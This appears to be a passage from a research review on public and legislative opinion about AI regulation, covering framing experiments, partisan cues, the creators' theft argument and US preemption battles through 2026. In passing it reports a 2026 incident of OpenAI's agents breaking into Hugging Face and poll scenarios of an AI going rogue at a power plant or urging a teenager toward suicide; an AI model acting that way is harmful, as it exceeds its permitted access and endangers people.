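Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave reasons and chose among nine policies. They also said whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the three speeches. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points.

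| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not reliable) |

The pessimistic speech changed people's reasons more than it changed their demand for intervention, and it hardly changed which policies they wanted. Support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies, for redistribution and for education rose slightly after all three speeches, including the optimistic one.

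Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. The optimistic and balanced speeches did reduce people's willingness to sign a petition, but the pessimistic speech, the closest to what campaigners for regulation say, did not. The petition results rest mostly on what people said they would do. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only 320 people, or 3%, went to the petition website and signed. The researchers could not link those signatures to the speeches. Of the 320, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

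The researchers also report that the speeches reduced polarisation, but they measured polarisation by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one. A country could become less polarised by that measure while its parties moved further apart. The effects did not differ significantly between left-wing and right-wing participants, which is more useful for judging whether the arguments divide parties. The speeches mostly moved people away from what they already believed. The optimistic speech lowered the demand for intervention among pessimists, and the other two made optimists worry more about jobs. This fits Coppock's view that people on opposite sides respond to an argument in similar ways.

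The politician in the experiment had no name or party, and 84% of participants said the survey did not seem politically oriented. The results show that a political speech about AI need not divide people, but the experiment did not test how people respond when the speaker is Donald Trump. The experiment also ended the day before the election that returned him to office. In his second term, he signed an order aimed at replacing state AI laws with a light national framework, which gave his supporters a party position to follow.

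### Adding a party's name

No published experiment appears to have measured people's support for a particular AI rule after they learned which party supports it. The closest studies attach party names to something other than a particular rule.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested whether partisans would dismiss news of AI deception by their own side. They told some Americans that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters and told others the same about Republicans. The accused parties did not become significantly less popular, but reading about the deception raised support for stricter AI regulation. Even among 1,477 respondents who mostly favoured the Republicans, 41% said yes to the most drastic question, whether to stop developing and using powerful AI immediately. However, respondents were reading about a party accused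 of wrongdoing, and they might react differently to a party that sponsors a law.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, varied the party of a candidate. (This is Lyman Stone, not Daniel Stone of Diffusion.) They work for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from regulating AI. About 6,200 voters each heard about one candidate in their district, either a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions:

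- making AI companies liable for harm to children
- limiting state AI laws
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres.

Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Harris voters strongly favoured Democrats who supported liability for harm to children, and Trump voters strongly favoured Republicans who did. Republican voters in strongly Republican states turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in Democratic states favoured them. Toscano and Stone conclude that no pro-AI position wins votes, but this overlooks the Republicans in Democratic states. They also warn that people are poor judges of whether an issue would change their vote.

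In the same survey, 70% of voters wanted major fines for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Existential arguments may therefore win as much support as safety arguments if the harm is specific and a company is to blame. None of the five scenarios involved the theft of people's work.

Preemption is also the best real-world example of a party leader's influence. While the White House was signalling support for it, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* found that Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure, and Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%. Trump's position had not won over most of his voters, but it may have made them less certain. Without a comparison group that had not heard his position,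 nobody can tell whether he caused any of the difference between the parties.

Research on other subjects suggests that party positions will have a modest effect on opinion about AI regulation. PoliSciData summarises an experiment in which 12,177 Americans read real news articles, either as published or with the parties' positions removed. Including the positions had mostly modest effects on opinion, smaller than in earlier experiments with artificial texts. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, examined why party influence varies so much. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people relied less on their party when they had clear information about the policy, but encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect on this. A writers' group that explains how a licence would work may therefore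 protect its support from party influence better than one that only accuses companies of theft.

Citing technology leaders can also divide people. Engagious (2026) first tried to make catastrophic risk credible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For a second round, the firm replaced the names with an account of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new script was much more persuasive, but the two rounds took place weeks apart, and news coverage of the incident could explain some of the improvement.

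Partisanship can also affect how people react to AI products. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. If parties begin to accuse particular companies of bias, opinions on regulating those companies could also split along party lines.

### Property or hostility to powerful firms

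People in both parties might accept the theft argument for different reasons. Some may object to anyone taking work without permission, while others may mainly dislike very large companies and their owners. The second reason may divide the parties, because hostility to the rich appeals to some parties' voters much more than to others'.

Diffusion asked Britons whether they would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 63.5% chose to rein in billionaires and 27.1% to support business. The table shows the answers by voting intention.

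| Answer | Conservative | Reform UK | Labour | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein in billionaires | 47% | 55% | 62% | 90% |
| Support business | 49% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| Not sure | 4% | 11% | 7% | 4% |

Diffusion calls this the only frame it tested that bridges the divide between Green and Reform voters, and suggests presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaire tech power. The options as Diffusion reports them mention neither AI nor copyright, so the result is evidence of attitudes toward billionaires rather than AI laws. The Reform majority is also uncertain, because only about 640 respondents intended to vote Reform. The margin of error after weighting is 5 or 6 points, so the true figure could be just under half. The 43-point gap between Green and Conservative voters is nearly twice the largest gap between American parties in the polls on AI regulation described earlier.

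There is some evidence that the theft frame appeals to more than hostility to the rich. If it worked only through that hostility, it should divide Conservatives about evenly. Diffusion's business-friendly Market Optimists mostly rejected the arguments against billionaires, yet on reflection they rated the copyright message 70 out of 100 for persuasiveness. In YouGov's 2024 poll, Republicans were slightly more opposed to unrestricted training than Democrats. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, support for curbing big technology companies rose by a similar amount after the speech that complained about "tech tycoons" and after the optimistic speech, which didn't, so the complaint itself did little to raise support.

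There is also evidence of hostility towards those who profit from AI. Many of the artists in the survey by Lovato and colleagues objected more to companies profiting from their work than to going unpaid. Toscano and Stone showed voters five quotations about AI without naming the speakers. In one, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said AI was installing "a rich and powerful elite", and 44% agreed, more than agreed with any of the three quotations in favour of AI. In Britain, 68% told Diffusion that AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

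Both motives probably matter, with concern for property counting for more among business-friendly voters and hostility to powerful firms among the rest. An experiment could separate them by having each person read one of four stories, in which either a giant company or a small start-up trains on work owned by either a novelist or a large film studio. If property is the motive, support for licensing should be similar in all four groups. If hostility is the motive, support should be highest when the giant copies the novelist and lowest when the start-up copies the studio.

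Until someone runs that test, campaigners would do well to avoid naming a particular billionaire. Among Reform voters, 44% view Musk favourably, compared with 3% of Green voters, so an attack on him would probably lose many of the Reform voters who want to rein in billionaires in general.

Hostility to powerful interests could still help keep a coalition together. In three survey experiments reported in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found that people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists or donors were behind its position. If a party opposed licensing, writers could point to any donations it had received from AI companies.

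### What "durable" can mean

An argument's effect can be called durable if it lasts for weeks, if it persists after an opponent replies, or if the argument's supporters stay united when a bill makes them give something up. Researchers have some evidence on all three for AI, but apparently none for the theft argument.

Battiston and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether effects last. About two months after their experiment they questioned 2,991 of the participants again, and the speeches no longer made any detectable difference to demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or to support for any specific policy. If those people were spread evenly over the four groups, the margin of error for a difference between two groups was:

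1.96 × √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 748) ≈ 0.049, or about 5 points

The follow-up would probably have detected the pessimistic speech's full 6.7-point effect, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. Between the speeches and the follow-up, Trump won the American election, the German government collapsed, and about 40% of participants read at least one article about AI or automation. The speeches also contained few facts. General research on how persuasion fades suggests that an argument with new information, such as that a company copied people's favourite author's books, might have a longer-lasting effect.

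The balanced speech gives a rough idea of how well the warning's effect would survive a debate. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, about 60% of the effect of the warning alone. People who read it were also less willing to sign a petition than people who read only the warning, so hearing both sides may reduce action more than it reduces support. But a politician who weighs both sides challenges the warning less strongly than a company that denies the accusation. In the University of Maryland survey on autonomous weapons, where people read both sides' arguments before choosing, support for a treaty was still 74% in 2025, down from 81% in 2024.

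Coalitions are more vulnerable to trade-offs between policies. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the choice was between a ban and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. A campaign for a ban could lose most of its apparent supporters if a rival bill offered standards.

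The trade-off with China divides the parties more, but support was still bipartisan in the April 2026 survey described earlier. Swartz also reports that a year before, majorities in both parties favored stricter rules when the question said American companies would become less competitive as a result.

None of these surveys asked people to weigh creators' rights against something else they might want. A realistic trade-off might be a federal bill that made AI companies pay authors but stopped states from passing their own AI laws. Republicans in strongly Republican states might reject the bill because it limits their states, and some artists would reject it because they do not want companies to use their work at any price. A survey could ask people who already support licensing whether they want that bill, then count how many in each party still do. That would be a much harder test of their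 support than asking whether companies should get permission.

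## Experiments and surveys with legislators

Public support becomes law only if legislators act on it. Legislators are harder to study than voters because there are few of them and most ignore researchers' emails. *Regulating AI* (2026) examines how American state officials think about AI, but it relies on committee reports instead of interviews because officials are so difficult to recruit. The paper acknowledges that the officials' personal views remain unknown.

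### Six emails about AI

The largest experiment on legislators and AI took place in late 2021. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe it in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people, and chose at random which of six emails each one received. Every email offered information about AI and an invitation to a webinar that December. The emails differed in their content, which was one of three kinds:

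- a story, such as the arrest of an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a facial recognition error
- expert information, meaning neutral facts with a fact sheet
- background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control.

Each kind came in two versions, one framing AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, including the rivalry between the United States and China, and the other as a matter of ethics and social harm. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended the webinar.

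The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that, compared with control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The competition and ethics frames did equally well, and this held in both parties. Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did offices in states with little experience of AI legislation.

The 34% and 28% are relative increases. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of offices engaged with the control email. Stories would then have raised engagement to 13.4% and expert information to 12.8%. With about 2,400 offices per kind of email, the margin of error on that 0.6-point difference would be about 2 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that stories do about as well as expert information, even on a technical subject, but no evidence that they do better.

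Clicking on a link or attending a webinar shows that the email caught someone's attention, possibly an assistant's, but not how the legislator would vote. A legislator who opposes regulation might attend to prepare for the debate. Equal interest in the two frames could also lead to opposite laws, since a legislator worried about China may want to subsidise AI companies, while one worried about wrongful arrests may want to restrict police software.

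A story can attract attention but also reduce support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Nobody knows whether a story about a novelist whose book is in a training set would have the same effect. Schiff and Schiff did not test the theft or existential frames, and their competition emails only roughly match the sovereignty frame.

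### What state legislators want

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues followed up the email experiment by separately inviting 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI. Of these, 129 offices (about 2%) responded. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. 73% chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the view that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable.

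The parties disagreed about how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups to listen to on AI. This doesn't necessarily hurt creators, because publishers and record companies are private companies too. Jacobson and colleagues found that businesses threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers helped draft a law on the software that courts use to decide whom to release before trial, because the software could reduce demand for bail.

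The Idaho debate is also one of the few documented cases in which a bill's supporters changed how they framed it to legislators. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised secrecy, saying that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois and Colorado, debates that centred on racial bias split the parties.

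But the Idaho sponsor changed the bill along with the argument, dropping a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, so legislators may have been responding to the weaker bill rather than the new argument. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only four cases, all of them bills that became law. The transparency argument would still suit a rule requiring disclosure of training data, which most of the artists surveyed by Lovato and colleagues wanted.

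### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, town and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. CivicPulse, a non-profit, drew the samples at random.

The officials gave their expectations for 2025 to 2050. Across both surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, 64% expected weaker data security and 59% expected more political polarisation. Smaller majorities expected a higher chance of war between great powers (56%) and a weaker American democracy (53%). Most (62%) were optimistic about innovation.

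Large majorities of the officials backed stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers who lose jobs to automation (76%), and rules to make sure AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%). Smaller majorities backed stronger antitrust policy (58%), stricter requirements for AI in court decisions (55%) and audits of hiring software for bias (52%). Each official saw five of the fifteen policies, so about 340 people rated each one. The margin of error is about 5 points, so support for the hiring audits may not be a majority. None of the fifteen policies concerned creators or training data.

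Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose sharply between the two surveys:

| Officials | 2022 | 2023 | Change | Share of the available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | +18 | 41% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 | 36% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 | 44% |

The last column divides each change by the distance between the 2022 figure and 100%. Republicans moved nearly three times as many percentage points as Democrats, but the two parties moved by similar amounts as a share of that distance. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the parties' shifts. Coppock found a similar pattern in persuasion experiments, though here nobody controlled what the officials heard. Different people answered each year, and much else happened besides ChatGPT, so the survey cannot show what caused the rise.

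Officials seem to have become more supportive of regulation in general, but their support for particular policies did not change significantly. Their expectations about AI's effects stayed the same in the main analysis, which counted "I don't know" answers as neutral. A second analysis estimated the missing opinions statistically and found that officials had become more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy and democracy. On a separate question about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100, the share expecting harm rose from 35% to 55%.

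Hatz and colleagues built a small framing experiment into that question. Before answering, a randomly chosen group of officials read a reminder that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. These officials were 0.12 points more positive about AI than the others on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.13). The reminder did not make officials more worried, but it never mentioned danger, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of extinction warnings.

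These officials are also unlikely to cast the most important votes on AI. More than half thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI within a few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make them.

Newer research looks at a national legislature. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper on a conjoint experiment about AI rules in South Korea's National Assembly, and a related paper under review on Korean legislative staff and policy experts. A conjoint experiment could show what legislators would give up to get a particular rule, which the American surveys did not cover.

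### Telling legislators what voters think

Campaigners often bring polls to meetings with lawmakers, hoping that a large majority will persuade them. Field experiments on subjects other than AI have had mixed results on whether this works.

Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

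In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) noted that this analysis ignored the possibility that legislators shared the results with one another. If they did, some legislators in the control group also knew what voters thought, and a simple comparison of the two groups would probably understate the effect. New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so any estimate from this experiment is imprecise.

Kalla and Porter (2020) had far less success in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. They invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first study and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

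The two results are less contradictory than they look because the experiments tested different things. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators figures about a decision they were about to make, and measured votes. Kalla and Porter offered a general source that legislators had to seek out, and measured beliefs. This suggests that a national poll showing 80% support for AI safety rules will influence legislators less than a poll of their own districts on a bill due for a vote. Legislators may also discount a poll that a campaign group paid for, which neither experiment examined.

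Direct contact from voters also seems to help. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes a randomised experiment in which legislators who got at least one phone call from a constituent asking them to support a bill were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support it. The effect did not differ by party. An argument that leads a few hundred people to call their legislators may therefore help a campaign more than one that slightly raises support among millions.

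### Briefings on extinction risk

Advocates of limits on the most powerful AI systems also brief lawmakers directly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the danger of losing control of AI, describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

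ControlAI has since reported on more than 140 briefings in the United States. Its advice reaches volunteers through guides such as the one-page *Cheat Sheet* from Torres (2026), which suggests trying new arguments on staff because they are frank about what works. The sheet also recommends quoting a poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI needs rules, and the head of Anthropic's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe for civilisation. Quoting that estimate may work poorly with some audiences. Conservatives in Engagious focus groups were unmoved by warnings from AI executives, though these participants were voters, not lawmakers.

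Reports like these show that many lawmakers will listen to a warning about extinction, but they are weak evidence about which frame works best. ControlAI briefed lawmakers on the threat from AI and did not randomly assign any of them to hear a different argument. Lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more interested in the subject than those who decline, and most politicians are polite to visitors. The people who judged how the meetings went had also given the briefings. The *Cheat Sheet* itself warns that "Small sample size ≠ truth".

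In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, political scientist Adam Zelizer describes running an experiment while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed each of about 75 legislators on four of them, picked at random. That gave about 300 cases in which a legislator was briefed on a bill and 900 in which the legislator was not. Legislators were more likely to cosponsor the bills on which Zelizer had briefed them.

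ControlAI could run a similar test by opening a random half of its meetings with extinction and the other half with a harm that already exists, then comparing how many lawmakers in each group back the same proposal. With 70 meetings of each kind, it could reliably detect only a large difference in support, such as 30% versus 53%. Several campaign groups would have to pool their meetings to detect a smaller one.

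News can also change lawmakers' minds while a briefing campaign is under way. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes how the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents drew Congress's attention. Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack. Bernie Sanders, an independent, was reportedly preparing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A group that briefed either senator that summer could not tell how much of his response was due to its argument and how much to the news.

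Some lawmakers were uneasy even before the attack. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April that turned to existential concerns. Members also raised more immediate worries, including federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images made from real people's likenesses, and AI that might refuse to let American forces take lethal action.

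## Campaigns and votes in which the theft argument was used

Campaigners have made the theft argument to lawmakers in two long political fights. In the United States, musicians, actors and writers joined a campaign to stop Congress from overriding state laws on AI. Their British counterparts fought a government plan to let companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners objected. Both campaigns had some success in blocking what they opposed, but by the middle of 2026 neither had produced a law that makes an AI company pay for the work it trains on.

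### The ban on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI. Supporters argued that differing state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the ban, that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

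The next day, 33 organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Gospel Music Association, responded in the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter asking the Senate's leaders to reconsider. The word "theft" appears in it once. Some state laws make companies disclose their training material, and the organisations argued that without such laws creators could hardly prove that a theft had occurred. They also warned about deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), biased systems and risks to public safety.

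The Senate's version made the ban a condition for federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to News From The States, though the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said the wording put $42 billion at risk. On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that cut the ban to five years and exempted child-protection laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

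The exemptions protected a state law only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Insurance Journal, 2025). More than 130 organisations objected that a law written specifically for AI burdens AI by design, so companies could challenge almost any of the exempted laws in court. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes their statement and one from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which said that even the ELVIS Act was at risk. Blackburn withdrew her support within a day or so and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

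That margin is a poor measure of how many senators wanted AI regulation. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike the ban, four Republicans had to join them. The outcome therefore depended on a few Republicans, especially Blackburn. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" had Blackburn kept to it, and Jim Steyer, who runs the child-safety group Common Sense Media, also thought that, only hours earlier, the ban had looked likely to survive. Once it was clearly going to lose, Republicans had no reason to defend it on the record, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

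### The reasons they gave

Brown and O'Brien (2025) recorded many of the arguments on both sides in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, and the rest are in the participants' own statements.

| Who | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| Senator Blackburn | Children, entertainers' voices and likenesses, authors, and the states' right to act while Congress does not |
| Senator Cantwell | State laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles |
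| Senator Merkley | A blanket ban with no federal plan for the risks |
| Republican governors | The powers of the states |
| Parents whose children had died | Chatbots that groom children and encourage suicide |
| Dockworkers' union | Jobs lost to automation |
| Human Artistry Campaign | Deepfakes, bias, and proof that companies took creators' work |

Creators were prominent in Blackburn's case against the ban. On the Senate floor, Blackburn praised the states for protecting "our entertainers". A week later, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) listed copyright infringement first among AI's harms, ahead of copied voices and sexual images of children. But the law at the centre of the negotiation, the ELVIS Act, concerns what people do with a finished AI system. It gives singers no claim over the recordings a company used to train one. The property that helped to defeat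 the ban was a person's voice. Copying a voice fits the usual idea of theft better than copying a novel does, because an impostor can take work that would have gone to the singer.

Cruz needed Republican votes, so the compromise he offered included exemptions for children and performers, the two groups Blackburn cared about most. None of the reported exemptions covered laws on disclosing training data, which the artists' letter had defended. Either Cruz did not think leaving those laws out would lose him votes, or the industry was unwilling to concede them.

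States' rights probably mattered at least as much as either. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, along with 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* (37 in Blackburn's article). A Republican senator who did not care about songwriters could still vote with their own governor. The argument also gave conservative groups such as the Heritage Foundation a reason to oppose the ban, alongside the liberal Center for American Progress.

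Senator Marsha Blackburn and the artists who signed the letter objected to overriding state AI laws without federal protections in their place, not to federal preemption as such. *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, quotes her as saying that states must be free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation". The artists set a similar condition, noting that Congress typically enacts a baseline of protection before it overrides the states.

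### Hawley's hearing and bill

The clearest use of the theft argument in Congress came two weeks after the vote, on 16 July, when Senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee hearing by saying it was about "the largest intellectual property theft in American history" (Publishers Weekly, *Senate Hearing Debates AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, 2025). The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025), lists three senators as present: Hawley and the Democrats Dick Durbin and Peter Welch.

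Hawley answered the legal objection that copying is not theft by arguing that if a company worth trillions can take an author's work and hide it, and the law does nothing about that, then "we need to change the law". IPWatchdog's *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft* (2025) gives the full remark, in which the author is the thriller writer David Baldacci. On this view, a ruling that training is fair use would strengthen the case for legislation.

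Five days later Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue AI companies. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), published by Hawley's office, shows that the bill covered personal data as well as copyrighted works, so people who had never published anything could also have a claim. Of all the American proposals, this one extends the accusation of theft furthest beyond copyright, but it relies on lawsuits over data and would not require testing of AI systems or create a regulator.

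### Voices, training and the next attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption tried again within months, and the arguments against them changed with the news.

| Attempt | Limit on state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban, then five years with exemptions | Senate struck it out, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | A ban on enforcing state AI laws | Congressional leaders left it out in December |
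| Executive order, December 2025 | Withholds federal funds from states with AI laws the administration opposes | Trump signed it; Democrats introduced a bill to repeal it |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Replaces state AI laws with federal rules | Draft for discussion |
| White House plan, March 2026 | Overrides "undue burdens" and bars states from regulating AI development | Recommendations to Congress |
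| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on state laws about AI development | Sponsors narrowed it and reissued part of it as the FRONTIER Act |

When the ban reappeared in November 2025, the Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) led with safety and the cost of living. In it, the group's Sacha Haworth spoke of products that kill people, discriminate and raise energy bills, and of children who had died since the summer vote. Representative Matsui's office (2025) published a letter from House members opposing the ban and the executive order then in draft. Creators were still in the alliance, and when congressional leaders dropped the ban, the unions quoted in the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO's *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025) welcomed the decision.

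Trump signed the executive order anyway. A bill to repeal it would stop the federal government from withholding money from states that adopt AI safeguards, according to Senator Chris Murphy's office (*Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends a federal right against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. It states the administration's belief that training AI on copyrighted material is lawful, but leaves the question to the courts and asks Congress not to influence their decision. It suggests that Congress might let rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, but says Congress should not address whether the companies need a licence. Novelists could then ask for a joint price, but a company that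 expected to win in court could refuse to pay it.

The same plan would bar states from regulating AI development. Training is the central part of development, so the ban would probably end the state disclosure laws that the artists had defended ten months earlier as their way to prove theft.

Even so, much of the creative sector welcomed the plan. SAG-AFTRA, which had signed the May 2025 letter, said it "strongly supports" the framework (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*). The Recording Academy, another signatory, described leaving fair use to the courts as a concession to creators (*White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*). The Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, also welcomed the framework (*MPA Statement on White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).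 The Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for rights holders, praised the administration's recognition of free-market licensing and did not mention preemption (Copyright Alliance, 2026).

The child-safety campaigners reacted differently. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), Steyer "fundamentally" disagreed with overriding the states and wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could build on. Groups that had opposed preemption together in 2025 now took opposite positions on a plan that contained a version of it. The actors' union may not have come round to preemption, since a union can praise the part of a document that concerns its members and stay quiet about the rest. Even so, its silence would help the White House pass the whole package nearly as much as its support would.

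Blackburn had published a rival draft two days before the White House plan. MeriTalk reports that it would preempt state laws while protecting "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". The draft also dealt directly with training on copyrighted work, which is why the Copyright Alliance applauded it and the Authors Guild welcomed it, in a statement collected in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from her office. Blackburn, who had led the fight against the ban, was now offering the trade described in July 2025, preemption in exchange for federal protections.

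The NO FAKES Act has gone furthest of the creators' bills. It would make people and companies liable for distributing an unauthorised digital replica of someone's voice or likeness, and platforms liable for knowingly hosting one. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists endorsers including SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the big record companies, an anti-rape charity, YouTube, TikTok, IBM and OpenAI. In mid-July, Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) described the bill as on its way to the full Senate.

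OpenAI's presence on that list makes sense because the bill restricts certain outputs but does not cover the recordings and films a company trained on. It also preempts future state laws on replicas, so companies would not have to follow a different rule in each state.

The bill's sponsors have moved somewhat away from the language of artists' property. Chris Coons, the leading Democrat among them, said that everyone deserves to own their voice and likeness, whether "Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". Ownership and child protection support the same rule here, which is rare and may be one reason the committee was unanimous. The bill still divided the groups that had fought the 2025 ban on state laws. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, writing for one of them, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called NO FAKES another layer of internet censorship.

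Rules for the most powerful systems were developed separately. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft in June 2026, and Roll Call (2026) noted that its three-year preemption had already brought Trahan significant criticism. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it disastrous. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the preemption and produced the FRONTIER Act. According to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, it would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. These are the sort of rules people worried about extinction want, but the case for them rested on preventing "the next major incident" and did not depend on who owns the training data.

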